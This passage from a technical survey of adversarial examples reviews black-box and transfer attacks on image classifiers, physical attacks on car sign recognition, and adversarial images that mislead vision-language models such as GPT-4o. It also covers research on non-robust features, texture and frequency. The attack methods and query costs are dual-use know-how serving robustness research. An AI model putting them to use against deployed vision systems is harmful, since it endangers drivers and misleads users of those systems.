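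An attacker who can see the classifier's scores can also work without the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes the colour of a randomly placed square and keeps the change if it brings the classifier closer to an error. On ImageNet, it needed between 1.8 and 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier method for causing any wrong label. It also beat some white-box attacks on standard benchmarks. It could do this because gradient masking, which can mislead PGD, has no effect on a random search. Croce and Hein later made Square Attack one of the four attacks in AutoAttack. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026), a paper on defending against such attacks, reports that the strongest score-based attacks need as few as dozens of queries per picture, while attacks that see only labels need thousands.

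### Following the boundary with labels alone

An attacker who sees only the label learns nothing from changing a picture until the label changes. The Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017), therefore starts with a picture that already has a wrong label, such as random static, and works back towards the original. Each step makes a small random move that keeps the distance to the original the same, then a small move towards the original. The attack keeps the new picture if the label is still wrong and otherwise tries again. It adjusts the size of the random moves until about half of them keep the wrong label, the share expected beside a boundary that is nearly flat at that scale.

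The changes it found were about as small as those of the best gradient attacks, but the search was slow. On one ImageNet network it needed an average of 1.2 million predictions per picture to converge, whereas DeepFool used about seven predictions and 37 gradient calculations. An attacker who only wants a change that people will overlook can stop much earlier. In one example, after about 10,000 predictions, the picture looked to people like only a cat, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

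The Boundary Attack discards failed moves, although they also carry information. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses both failed and successful moves. In the two-input example, suppose the attacker knows that (0.6, 0.5) has label A and (0.2, 0.9) has label B. He repeatedly halves the line between them to find the boundary near (0.53, 0.57), then tries small random moves from there. The moves that lead to label B point, on average, along (−2, +1), the direction a white-box attacker would get from the weights. He takes a step that way, searches for the boundary again between the new point and the original, and repeats.

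This cut the number of queries the attack needed by a factor of roughly twenty. With 1,000 queries per picture, its changes stayed within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 8/255 for about 70% of the pictures, a rate the Boundary Attack reached only after 20,000. Forcing a particular wrong label still took many queries. On ImageNet, 25,000 were not enough for Chen and colleagues to match the small changes that targeted white-box attacks find.

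Label-only attacks are also useful for testing defences. Defensive distillation, a training method that makes the slopes of the loss vanish, had cut the success rate of gradient attacks from nearly 100% to 0.5%. Brendel and colleagues still fooled distilled networks with a label-only attack. It needed changes about 8% larger than for ordinary networks on MNIST and about 50% larger on CIFAR-10, so distillation had added little real robustness.

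Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial services from Clarifai, one for recognising brands and one for recognising celebrities, using only the names the services returned. These were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. A few pictures needed only the usual tiny changes, but most needed changes at least a hundred times as large, which sometimes left visible noise. The paper shows five pictures for each service and gives no success rate.

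### Training a substitute

All of these attacks use their queries to alter one picture and have to start again for the next. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), Papernot, Jha and colleagues instead use queries to train a copy of the classifier, which they can then attack using its gradient as often as they like.

The attacker begins with a small set of pictures, for instance ten handwritten examples of each digit, and asks the target classifier for their labels. He trains a network of his own, the substitute, on these. For each picture $x$ he then makes a new one,

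$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x F_c(x)\big),$$

where $F_c$ is the substitute's output for the label $c$ that the target gave, and $\lambda$ is the step size. The new pictures lie in directions in which the substitute's answer changes quickly, so the target's labels for them help to place the boundary. Each round doubles the set and retrains the substitute. Asking for labels on random noise didn't work, probably because noise looks nothing like the pictures the target was built for.

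Papernot and colleagues tested this on MetaMind, an online service that automatically trained a network on a customer's data. They uploaded MNIST and received a classifier that was 94.97% accurate, without learning its architecture or how MetaMind had trained it. They then drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad and doubled the set six times, to 6,400 labelled images. The resulting substitute was only 67% accurate on MNIST. Yet when they used it to alter test digits with FGSM, with a budget of 0.3, MetaMind's network mislabelled 78.72% of them. Starting from 150 MNIST digits instead of the trackpad drawings raised this to 84.24%.

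The substitute can also expose gradient masking. Papernot and colleagues trained an MNIST network on FGSM examples with a budget of 0.15, then attacked it with a budget of 0.3. FGSM examples made with the network's own gradient fooled it on 10.1% of digits, while those made with a substitute's gradient fooled it on 38.5%. Athalye and colleagues later listed it as one of the warning signs of gradient masking when an attack without access to the network's gradient does better than one with access. When the training budget was also 0.3, the substitute attack succeeded on only 1.3% of digits.

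The costs of the attacks differ by several orders of magnitude:

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Goal and test | Success rate | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues | All scores | Chosen label, ImageNet, budget 0.05 | 99.2% | 11,550 per picture (median) |
| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label and its score | Chosen label, ImageNet, budget 0.05 | 93.6% | 49,624 per picture (median) |
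| Ilyas and colleagues | Top label | Chosen label, ImageNet, budget 0.05 | 90% | 2.7 million per picture (median) |
| Chen and colleagues | Top label | Any wrong label, CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | about 70% | 1,000 per picture |
| Papernot and colleagues | Top label | Any wrong label, MNIST on Amazon's platform, budget 0.3 | 96.19% | 800 in total |

The attacks in the last two rows needed few queries partly because any wrong label counted and the pictures were small. Amazon's classifier was also an easy target, a simple linear model with an accuracy of about 92%. Google's classifier had about the same accuracy and mislabelled 88.94% of the altered digits after the same 800 queries, but Papernot and colleagues could not find out what kind of model it was. Both platforms were commercial, but the researchers had trained the classifiers for the test, and nobody was using them to read digits.

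Prices and query limits constrain these attacks in practice. Ilyas and colleagues report that Clarifai charged about $2.40 per 1,000 predictions after the first 2,500. At that rate, the attack using all scores would cost about $22 per picture, and the attack using only labels would cost about $6,500.

### What shared errors reveal

A substitute attack works only if changes made to fool one classifier also fool another, which researchers call transfer. Transfer is also evidence about what causes the errors. If they came only from accidents of one network's training, the same changes should fool other networks no more often than random noise does.

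Szegedy and colleagues tested transfer by splitting the 60,000 MNIST training digits into two halves. They trained two networks of different sizes on one half, and a third network with the same architecture as the smaller one on the other half. They then altered test digits by the smallest amount that fooled one network and tested the other networks on them. At this size, transfer was mostly weak. Networks misclassified 5% to 8% of the digits altered to fool a network trained on the other half, compared with about 2% of unaltered digits.

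They then enlarged the changes by roughly two-thirds, and the results separated clearly:

| Networks compared | Same architecture? | Error rate on transferred digits |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the same half | No | 96% and 98% |
| Trained on different halves | Yes | 27% and 43% |
| Trained on different halves | No | 22% and 50% |

Each row gives the lower and the higher rate for the two directions of transfer. Random noise of the same size caused errors on fewer than 3% of the digits. Adversarial examples transferred far better than that even between networks with no training pictures in common, so the networks' errors depend partly on something that both halves share. The particular training pictures also matter a great deal, and in this test they mattered more than the architecture. The test was small, with three simple networks and one set of digits. Both halves also came from the same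 population, so the test doesn't show what would happen with data collected differently.

Papernot and colleagues tested transfer across more architectures, using nine substitutes for one MNIST network. At a budget of 0.4, between 43% and 76% of the altered digits fooled the target. They call the effect of architecture limited, but a spread of more than 30 points seems large. The best substitute had the same architecture as the target, and removing the convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter across the picture, caused the largest drop. A substitute's accuracy was a poor guide to how well its examples transferred. In a similar test on road signs, examples from a substitute with 60% accuracy transferred about as well as those from substitutes with 71%.

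These results fit the non-robust-feature account, but transfer needs less agreement between networks than that account suggests. In the earlier example, an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can shift the score of a linear classifier with 3,072 weights of size 0.01 by 0.96. If a second classifier has weights of the same size, and 60% of them match the first classifier's in sign, the same attack still shifts the second one's score by about 0.19, because the effects of the other 40% cancel only part of the shift. Random noise typically shifts it by 0.017, so two classifiers can share many errors even when 40% of their weights differ in sign.

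Some transfer may come from patterns that people use too. In another MNIST experiment, Szegedy and colleagues attacked a linear classifier trained with a very strong penalty on large weights. The altered digits fooled one neural network 48% of the time and another 47% of the time, while noise more than twice as large fooled them at most 5% of the time. Tanay and Griffin found that the changes needed to fool this kind of linear classifier look like the difference between the average images of two digits, so any reasonable classifier would respond to them.

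Agreement on the same wrong label is weaker evidence than it looks. As Papernot and colleagues increased the budget, MetaMind's network labelled most altered digits as a 4 or an 8. If two networks both tend to give strange inputs the same few labels, they will often make the same mistake without having learned the same pattern. Networks also share training methods and layer types, and none of these experiments varied only the data on a large scale.

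### Changes that survive a camera

An attacker who puts a sign beside a road cannot control the pixel values the camera records. Printing alters the colours, and the image also changes with angle, distance and light. Suppose the two inputs of the small classifier are brightness values, and the light adds an amount $s$ to both. The score then rises by $2s - s = s$. A change of 0.07 to each input lowers the original score of 0.2 to −0.01 and fools the classifier, but slightly brighter light raises the score back above zero. To fool the classifier for every $s$ between −0.1 and 0.1, the attacker must get the score at $s = 0$ below −0.1, which takes a change of more than 0.1 to each input.

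The general method is to include the variation in the search. The attacker chooses a set $T$ of transformations, such as rotations, changes of scale and changes of lighting, and maximises the average

$$\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log p(c_{\text{target}} \mid t(x'))\big] .$$

At each step, the attacker draws random transformations, computes the gradient through each one and averages the results. Athalye and colleagues used the same averaging to break defences that randomly alter their inputs.

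In 2017, Athalye, Engstrom, Ilyas and Kwok used this method and the weights of an ImageNet network to design the surface pattern of a 3D-printed turtle. They photographed the turtle 100 times from various viewpoints, and the network labelled it a rifle in 82 photographs, another wrong class in 16 and a turtle in two. In the same year, Brown and colleagues designed the adversarial patch, a bright round sticker that they made no attempt to hide. They optimised it over many pictures, positions and sizes so that it would work beside objects it had not been optimised for. When they placed a printed copy next to a banana, a network labelled the scene a toaster, though people still recognise the banana.

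Attacks on road signs attracted more attention because of the danger. In 2018, Eykholt and colleagues stuck black and white rectangles on a stop sign, and a neural network classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in every photograph from the stationary test and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. The network was a small research model, and the attackers again had full access to it.

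### Production cars

The cars people drive use systems whose designs are secret. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They tried to make stop signs and 25 mph signs undetectable, using the three published attacks that had shown some transfer in the physical world. They had to rebuild all three because none of the original teams had released its code. They prepared each attack on two public detection networks and drove the cars towards the signs at 5 mph on a rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons.

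That made 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and public network, and they ran each one three times. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two. The attacks therefore succeeded in 6.67% of cases, compared with an average transfer rate of 51.6% in the papers that introduced them. Both successes were against the stop-sign function of the same car, which recognised the altered speed limit signs every time. One attack failed against every car, although its inventors had reported a transfer rate of 89.8%.

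Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the reason. After detecting a sign for one second, three of the four cars kept it in memory for at least a minute and cleared it only after driving past its position. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed throughout the approach. With an independent 90% chance in each of five stretches of road, he would succeed overall only 59% of the time. An attacker who wants the car to detect a sign that isn't there needs to succeed only once, so a 20% chance in each stretch would give him a 67% chance overall. When Wang and colleagues recalculated published results with memory included, the success rates of some hiding attacks fell from roughly 50% to 90% to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full access to the detector.

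But memory can't be the main explanation for the road test results, because the only car without it resisted every attack and the only car that failed had it. More likely, the changes designed to fool the public networks didn't transfer to most of the commercial ones.

The two successes show that products on sale can fail this way, at least at low speed and in good light. But the researchers made every altered sign themselves, so the test doesn't measure how often real attackers attempt this. We also can't identify the cause from it, because nobody outside the companies knows what data or networks the cars use.

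### Vision-language models

More recent tests target vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and answer in text. Researchers again alter the picture using public models, then submit it to a closed one. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (2025) describes pictures of cats that GPT-4V identified as dogs after they were altered using the open model Florence-2. This was a small demonstration, and the paper gives no success rate for it.

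*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claims a success rate of over 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. This is much higher than the rate for the cars, but the two figures measure different things. An attacker can send a chatbot the altered file directly, so printing, distance and weather don't interfere. The chatbot also answers in free text, so the researchers have to decide how wrong a description must be for the attack to count as a success.

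*Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that plain transfer works less well on the closed models GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 than on open models, and attributes this to a larger gap between the public models and the target. For the closed models, the attack therefore used several public models at once and varied the picture during the search. This makes sense if transfer depends on what models have in common, since a change that fools several models under many variations is less likely to rely on a quirk of any one.

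*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* found that newer models that reason at length before answering were as easy to fool as their ordinary counterparts, or easier. The paper suggests this is because the reasoning happens only in text, while both versions share similar visual components. If that is right, the error occurs before the reasoning starts, and the model then reasons from a false description of the picture.

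## Experiments that change what the training data contain

The transfer experiments did not show whether networks share errors because of their training data or because of their similar designs and training methods. A more direct test is to alter the training images, keep the training method the same, and see how the new network's errors change.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiments of this kind and uses the results to argue that adversarial examples arise from non-robust features.

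### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues state their definitions for two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature is any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number, scaled so that its average over the data is 0 and the average of its square is 1. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some positive $\rho$, if it is correlated with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] \ge \rho .$$

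It is $\gamma$-robustly useful if a correlation of at least $\gamma$ remains after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to every picture:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] \ge \gamma .$$

Here $\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes within the budget, and "inf" stands for the lowest value the attacker can reach. A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but fails the second for every $\gamma \geq 0$.

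Suppose a picture has two values, $x_1$ and $x_2$. They are 0.5 and 0.01 in the class labeled 1, and −0.5 and −0.01 in the class labeled −1. The scaled features $f_1 = 2x_1$ and $f_2 = 100x_2$ each equal the label, so both have a usefulness of 1. An attacker who can move each value by 0.03 can change $f_1$ by up to 0.06 and $f_2$ by up to 3, which lowers the first feature's correlation with the label to 0.94 and the second's to −2.

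*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out a flaw in the definition. Suppose the picture has a third value that is 0.01 or −0.01 at random, whatever the class. The feature $f_3 = 100x_3$ is useless, but the mixture $(f_1 + f_3)/\sqrt{2}$ has a usefulness of about 0.71, which an attacker can reduce to about −1.46. The mixture therefore counts as a useful, non-robust feature, although its useful part is robust and its fragile part predicts nothing. The team behind the definition accepted the point and replied that their experiments, though not their formulas, rule out this kind of mixture.

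### Rebuilding pictures from robust features

Nobody can list the features in a photograph and delete the fragile ones. Ilyas and colleagues instead used an adversarially trained network as a filter:

1. They adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10 with an L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over a picture, this is a change of about two brightness levels per value.
2. For each training picture, they took another training picture at random and altered it in 1,000 gradient steps, until the network's last layer before the class scores gave nearly the same outputs for both.
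3. They gave the altered picture the label of the picture it now matched.
4. They trained a new network on these pictures in the ordinary way and tested it on the original test set.

The starting picture in step 2 is unrelated to the label, so whatever remains of it should be useless for training. The features that predict the label should be mainly those the robust network uses. As a control, the team repeated the procedure with an ordinary network as the filter.

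| Training pictures | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Ordinary | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0% |
| Original | Adversarial | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Rebuilt with the robust network | Ordinary | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Rebuilt with the ordinary network | Ordinary | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0% |

Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures gave a network some robustness, even though the training included no attacks. The control network had almost none, so rebuilding alone doesn't explain the result. The team ran PGD for up to 2,500 steps and also tried the margin loss of Carlini and Wagner, and accuracy levelled off at about 48% at the smaller budget, so a weak attack doesn't explain it either.

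Still, most of the robust network's resistance at the larger budget did not carry over to the network trained on rebuilt pictures. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and measured robustness under L∞ budgets. With changes of up to 3/255, a network trained on rebuilt pictures had a robust accuracy of 42.2%, compared with 3.7% for a network trained in the ordinary way on the originals. At the usual 8/255, its robust accuracy was 2.0%, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained network.

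Crawford and colleagues then used the new network as the filter and rebuilt the pictures a second time. The results looked much like those from an ordinary network, which suggests that the new network had gone back to using non-robust features. They explain that a robust feature can be a combination of many non-robust ones, so a network can learn the non-robust parts even from pictures meant to contain only robust features. Changing the data can change robustness, but this method is a poor substitute for adversarial training.

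### Training on wrong labels

The other experiment by Ilyas and colleagues asks whether non-robust features are enough to classify new pictures:

1. They trained an ordinary network on the original data.
2. For each training picture, they chose a target class. In one version, they chose it at random. In the other, it was always the next class in the list, so every cat got the target "deer" and every dog the target "frog".
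3. They attacked the picture with 100 steps of PGD until the network gave it the target label, within the same small budget of 0.5.
4. They labelled the altered picture with the target class.
5. They trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unaltered test pictures with their correct labels.

They did the same with Restricted ImageNet, a selection of ImageNet photographs grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and insect. The accuracies on the normal test pictures were:

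| Training data | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Attacked pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Attacked pictures, next-class labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

To a person, every label in the next-class training set is wrong; the pictures labelled "deer", for example, all show cats. Someone who learned the classes from it would call the cats in the test set deer and score zero. The network trained on this set labelled 43.7% of the test pictures correctly and gave the next-class label to only 16.2%. Only a change too small to see connected the training pictures labelled "deer" to real deer. If that change had merely exploited an accident of the first network, it would not have helped another network recognise deer in unaltered photographs.

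A control supports this reading. When the team used an adversarially trained network to make the next-class pictures, a new network trained on them labelled only 5.8% of the test pictures correctly and gave 65.5% the next-class label, as a person who learned from those pictures would. The earlier results also held on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers had collected separately, where the networks trained on random and next-class labels scored 55% and 44%.

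Ilyas and colleagues used the same data to study transfer. They trained five architectures on the next-class pictures and measured the test accuracy of each. They also measured how often adversarial examples from the original network fooled ordinary networks of each architecture. The architectures with the highest test accuracy were also fooled most often, as the non-robust-feature account predicts.

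### Could the information have come from elsewhere?

The online journal Distill published six comments on the paper in August 2019, along with the team's replies, under the title *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019). Two of the comments suggest other sources for what the networks learned from wrong labels.

One possible source is a faint trace of robust features. Suppose a robust feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can move it by 0.1. Because the labels are random, half of the pictures labelled "cat" show dogs, and the feature's original values don't predict the label. The attack adds 0.1 to the feature in pictures with the target "cat" and subtracts 0.1 in those with the target "dog", which makes it slightly correlated with the new label. Goh (2019) tested for this in *Robust Feature Leakage* by training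 a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of the random-label pictures. It reached 23.5% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with the 10% expected by chance. More complex robust features might have shown a larger leak.

On the next-class pictures, the same classifier reached only 6.81%. The attack can't reverse robust features, so in that version these features still match the wrong class and lead the network away from the correct answer. The 43.7% is therefore better evidence for non-robust features than the higher 63.3%.

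The labels are another possible source, since a trained network chose which pictures went with them. In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and had it label the CIFAR-10 training set. He discarded every picture it labelled correctly and trained a new network on the 18,768 mistakes, without altering any pixels. The new network scored 49.7% on the normal test set. He also had a digit classifier label pictures of clothing, and a new network trained on those labels recognised 91% of real MNIST digits. Wallace concludes that these experiments, like the relabelling experiment, are cases of distillation, in which one network recovers another's behaviour from its outputs.

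Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply in *Discussion and Author Responses* that only features can pass from one network to another, because the experiment also works between different architectures. If a network mislabels a horse as a frog because the background is green, training on that mistake teaches the next network to associate green with frogs, which is often correct. Distillation and feature learning may therefore be the same process. Their reply seems right for the original experiment, since a copied feature can help with new photographs only if it predicts their labels. But the comment shows that a network can learn from wrong labels without any adversarial change, so this kind of learning isn't by itself a sign of non-robust features.

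### Adversarial examples that carry no useful feature

The most important challenge came from Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He looked for adversarial examples that exploit quirks of a single network. His attack uses the network he wants to fool, $f$, and ten others, $f_i$, with the same architecture but different random starting weights. Each step is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\Big(x^t - \alpha\big(\nabla_x L(f, x^t, c_{\text{target}}) + \tfrac{1}{10}\textstyle\sum_i \nabla_x L(f_i, x^t, c^*)\big)\Big).$$

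The first gradient moves the picture towards the target class according to $f$. The second keeps the other ten networks classifying it correctly. A change that made the picture more like the target class in general would affect all eleven networks, so the search has to find one that affects only $f$.

Nakkiran then tested whether these pictures fooled a newly trained network, and repeated the next-class experiment with them:

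| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Fools $f$ | Fools a new network | After next-class training: correct label | After next-class training: next-class label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The new attack fools its target almost every time, but its pictures fool almost no other network. A network trained on them learns nothing about the target class and instead learns what a person would learn from the same pictures. So the same network has both kinds of adversarial examples near the same pictures, and the attack method determines which kind the attacker finds.

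The PGD rows also qualify the original result. Ilyas and colleagues had argued that networks can rely more on non-robust features than on robust ones even when both are available, and their own network did so by 43.7% to 16.2%. In Nakkiran's L∞ version, the network relied more on robust features. It still gave far more correct labels than one that had learned only the visible content, so non-robust features contributed, but how much they contribute depends on the attack and the network.

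A second example in the same comment has no fragile pattern in the data. Each picture is entirely black (−1) or entirely white (1), with a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 of these pictures. After one pass through the data, before it had memorised the wrong labels, the network was robust. Once it fitted 99.9% of the training labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 were enough to change its answer on almost every test picture.

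Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that repairing the faults of individual networks will therefore not be enough. They had never meant that all adversarial examples come from such features, or that the dataset alone is responsible. They also noted that the pictures that failed to transfer were the ones from which networks learned nothing, which supports the link between transfer and shared features.

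Standard attacks on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks do alter patterns that help to classify new pictures, and this narrower claim still holds after the exchange. The paper's title is broader, and Nakkiran's examples refute it if it is read as a statement about all adversarial examples.

### Later tests

To estimate how common each kind of adversarial example is, Crawford and colleagues trained four more copies of a CIFAR-10 network from different random starts. For each example that fooled the original network, they measured how much the average output of the four copies changed, as a fraction of the typical difference in output between real pictures of the original class and real pictures of the mistaken class. A score near 0 means the change affected only the attacked network, and a score near 1 means the copies responded as they would to a real picture of the mistaken class.

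With a budget of 3/255, 39.6% of the adversarial examples scored below 0.1. The share fell to 14.5% at 5/255 and 0.2% at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. So at that budget, PGD almost always makes changes that also affect the copies. For an adversarially trained network, 36.6% still scored below 0.1 at 8/255, and it took a budget of 32/255 to reduce the share to 3.5%.

Examples that exploit one network's quirks were also much less stable. When the team applied the random crops, flips, rotations and colour changes used in training, 86% of pictures made by Nakkiran's method went back to their correct label, while pictures made by ordinary PGD kept the wrong label 95% of the time.

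These shares assume that transfer indicates a real pattern in the data. But the four copies had the same architecture, training pictures and training method as the attacked network, so a weakness that comes from the architecture would also count as a feature of the data. The true share of adversarial examples that rely on useful features could therefore be lower.

Most of this evidence comes from CIFAR-10. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-label experiment on five collections of small medical images in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*. The new networks beat chance on all five. They reached 59.24% accuracy on a set of tissue slides, where guessing would give 11%, and 81.62% on chest X-rays, where guessing would give 50%. Goh's objection applies here too. Random labels let robust features leak in, so some of this accuracy may come from those features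 instead.

Mouton and colleagues also used adversarial training to make networks rely less on such features. On the tissue slides, this lowered accuracy on normal test pictures from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised it from 24.89% to 45.78% on pictures with blur, noise, altered contrast and similar damage. On retinal scans, accuracy on damaged pictures rose from 27.72% to 60.90%. The features that helped on normal pictures seem to have been unreliable once the pictures changed, even without an attacker. However, the damage was artificial, and adversarial training changes more than which features a network uses.

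It is less certain that these features are useful in general. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that they help mainly in supervised training, where a network learns from labels, and much less in methods that learn from pictures without labels. If so, a feature's usefulness depends on the training task as well as the data. *Natural Jammers* (2026) reports that non-robust features can mislead ordinary networks on unaltered pictures, and identifies a set of test pictures on which robust networks do better. Such a set is not surprising in itself, since two classifiers that make different errors will each do better on some pictures. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) instead attributes the relabelling result to interference between useful features inside the network.

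### Removing texture

The relabelling experiment shows that networks use patterns people don't see, but it doesn't identify those patterns. Other researchers have chosen a cue they can name, removed it from the training pictures and measured the effect.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) changed the textures in the training data. They first made pictures in which shape and texture disagree, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. When people named one of the two classes, they chose the shape 95.9% of the time. A standard ImageNet network chose it 22.1% of the time.

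They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. This keeps the outlines of the objects but replaces their surface texture, so texture no longer predicts the class. A network with the same architecture, trained on these repainted images (Stylized-ImageNet), chose shape 81.4% of the time. The preference for texture therefore came at least partly from the training pictures rather than the architecture.

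A network can evidently do well on the original pictures without learning much about overall shape. A network trained on them had the correct class among its top five guesses for 92.9% of normal photographs, but only 16.4% of repainted ones. The network trained on repainted pictures scored 79.0% on repainted pictures and 82.6% on normal photographs, even though it wasn't trained on any normal photographs. It was also more robust to many kinds of image noise. But noise is not an adversarial attack, so these results don't show that texture causes adversarial examples.

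Later work has weakened the conclusions about shape:

- Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of the preference for texture to random cropping, a routine step that shows the network only part of each training picture. Colour distortion, noise and blur during training reduced the preference without any repainting.
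- Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021), in *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, found that the variety of styles in the training pictures accounts for the better handling of noise. The stronger preference for shape was a by-product.
- Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, questioned the original measurement, since forcing a choice between two cues doesn't show how much a network needs either one. They suppressed shape, texture and colour separately and concluded that these networks rely mostly on local shape.

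### Filtering by spatial frequency

A picture can also be split by spatial frequency. Low frequencies are gradual changes in brightness, and high frequencies are fine detail. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, filtered CIFAR-10 pictures and photographs of house numbers in ways that left the objects easy for a person to recognise. They trained networks on one version and tested them on the others. Accuracy differed by up to 28 percentage points between versions. The networks had evidently learned statistics of the pictures that the filters changed.

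In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), Yin, Lopes and colleagues filtered much more heavily, removing all but the high frequencies from ImageNet. The resulting pictures look almost uniformly grey to people, but a network trained and tested on them still reached about 50% accuracy with 1,000 classes. This shows more directly than the relabelling experiment that photographs contain predictive patterns people can't see, because no trained network was used to make the pictures or choose their labels.

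Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training made CIFAR-10 networks more resistant to changes at middle and high frequencies but less resistant to changes at low ones. Accuracy on pictures with artificial fog, which is mostly a low-frequency change, fell from 85.7% to 55.3%. Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, later found that the frequencies an attack uses depend on the dataset. This suggests that the training data influence which patterns are fragile. No single frequency band accounts for adversarial examples, so blurring away high frequencies would not remove them all.

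### Altering the pictures without altering their meaning

The texture and frequency experiments mostly measured robustness to noise and other damage. Ding, Lui and colleagues (2019) looked at adversarial attacks in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions*. They made new versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in which every object stayed recognisable, then trained and tested separate networks on each version. For CIFAR-10, they pushed pixel values towards the extremes:

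$$x' = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\operatorname{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p} .$$

With $p = 2$ the picture stays the same, and as $p$ grows, every pixel value approaches 0 or 1. The MNIST digits were blurred by averaging neighbouring pixels.

Ordinary networks had similar clean accuracies on all versions of a dataset, but the robust accuracy of adversarially trained networks changed greatly. It rose as the CIFAR-10 pictures became more saturated and fell as the digits became smoother. The classes, the number of pictures and the training method stayed the same, so the difference must come from the pixel values.

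Part of the effect may come from the way the budget is measured. With a budget of 8/255, pixel values of 0.4 and 0.6 are about six budgets apart. Full saturation turns them into 0 and 1, about 32 budgets apart, so the attacker can do less with the same budget. That is a gain in robustness under the usual definition, but it doesn't mean that the network has learned to recognise objects differently. As Ilyas and colleagues noted, it is also unclear how well such networks would do on the original test pictures.

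Because these experiments keep the training method fixed, they can identify causes that lie in the data, but only for the datasets and methods tried. For example, training on Nakkiran's black and white pictures produced a robust network after one pass and a fragile one after twenty, so the result of an experiment that changed only the data would have depended on when training stopped.

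## Experiments that change how much training data there is

Adversarial training can make a network robust on nearly all of its training pictures but leave it fragile on new ones. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network that resisted PGD attacks on essentially the whole training set but classified only 47% of the test pictures correctly under attack. Without an attack, it classified about 87% of the same test pictures correctly, so its main weakness on new pictures was resisting attacks. On MNIST, the gap between training and test robustness was small. A gap like the one on CIFAR-10 usually means that a model had too few training examples, and the team set out to calculate how many more a robust classifier needs than an ordinary one.

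### When one example is enough

They did the calculation for an artificial problem with two classes, labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers with the distribution

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\theta,\; \sigma^2 I),$$

which means the class average $y\theta$ plus independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ on every number. The list $\theta$ has length $\sqrt{d}$, so its entries are typically about 1 in size. The noise is allowed to grow with the dimension, up to a constant times $d^{1/4}$.

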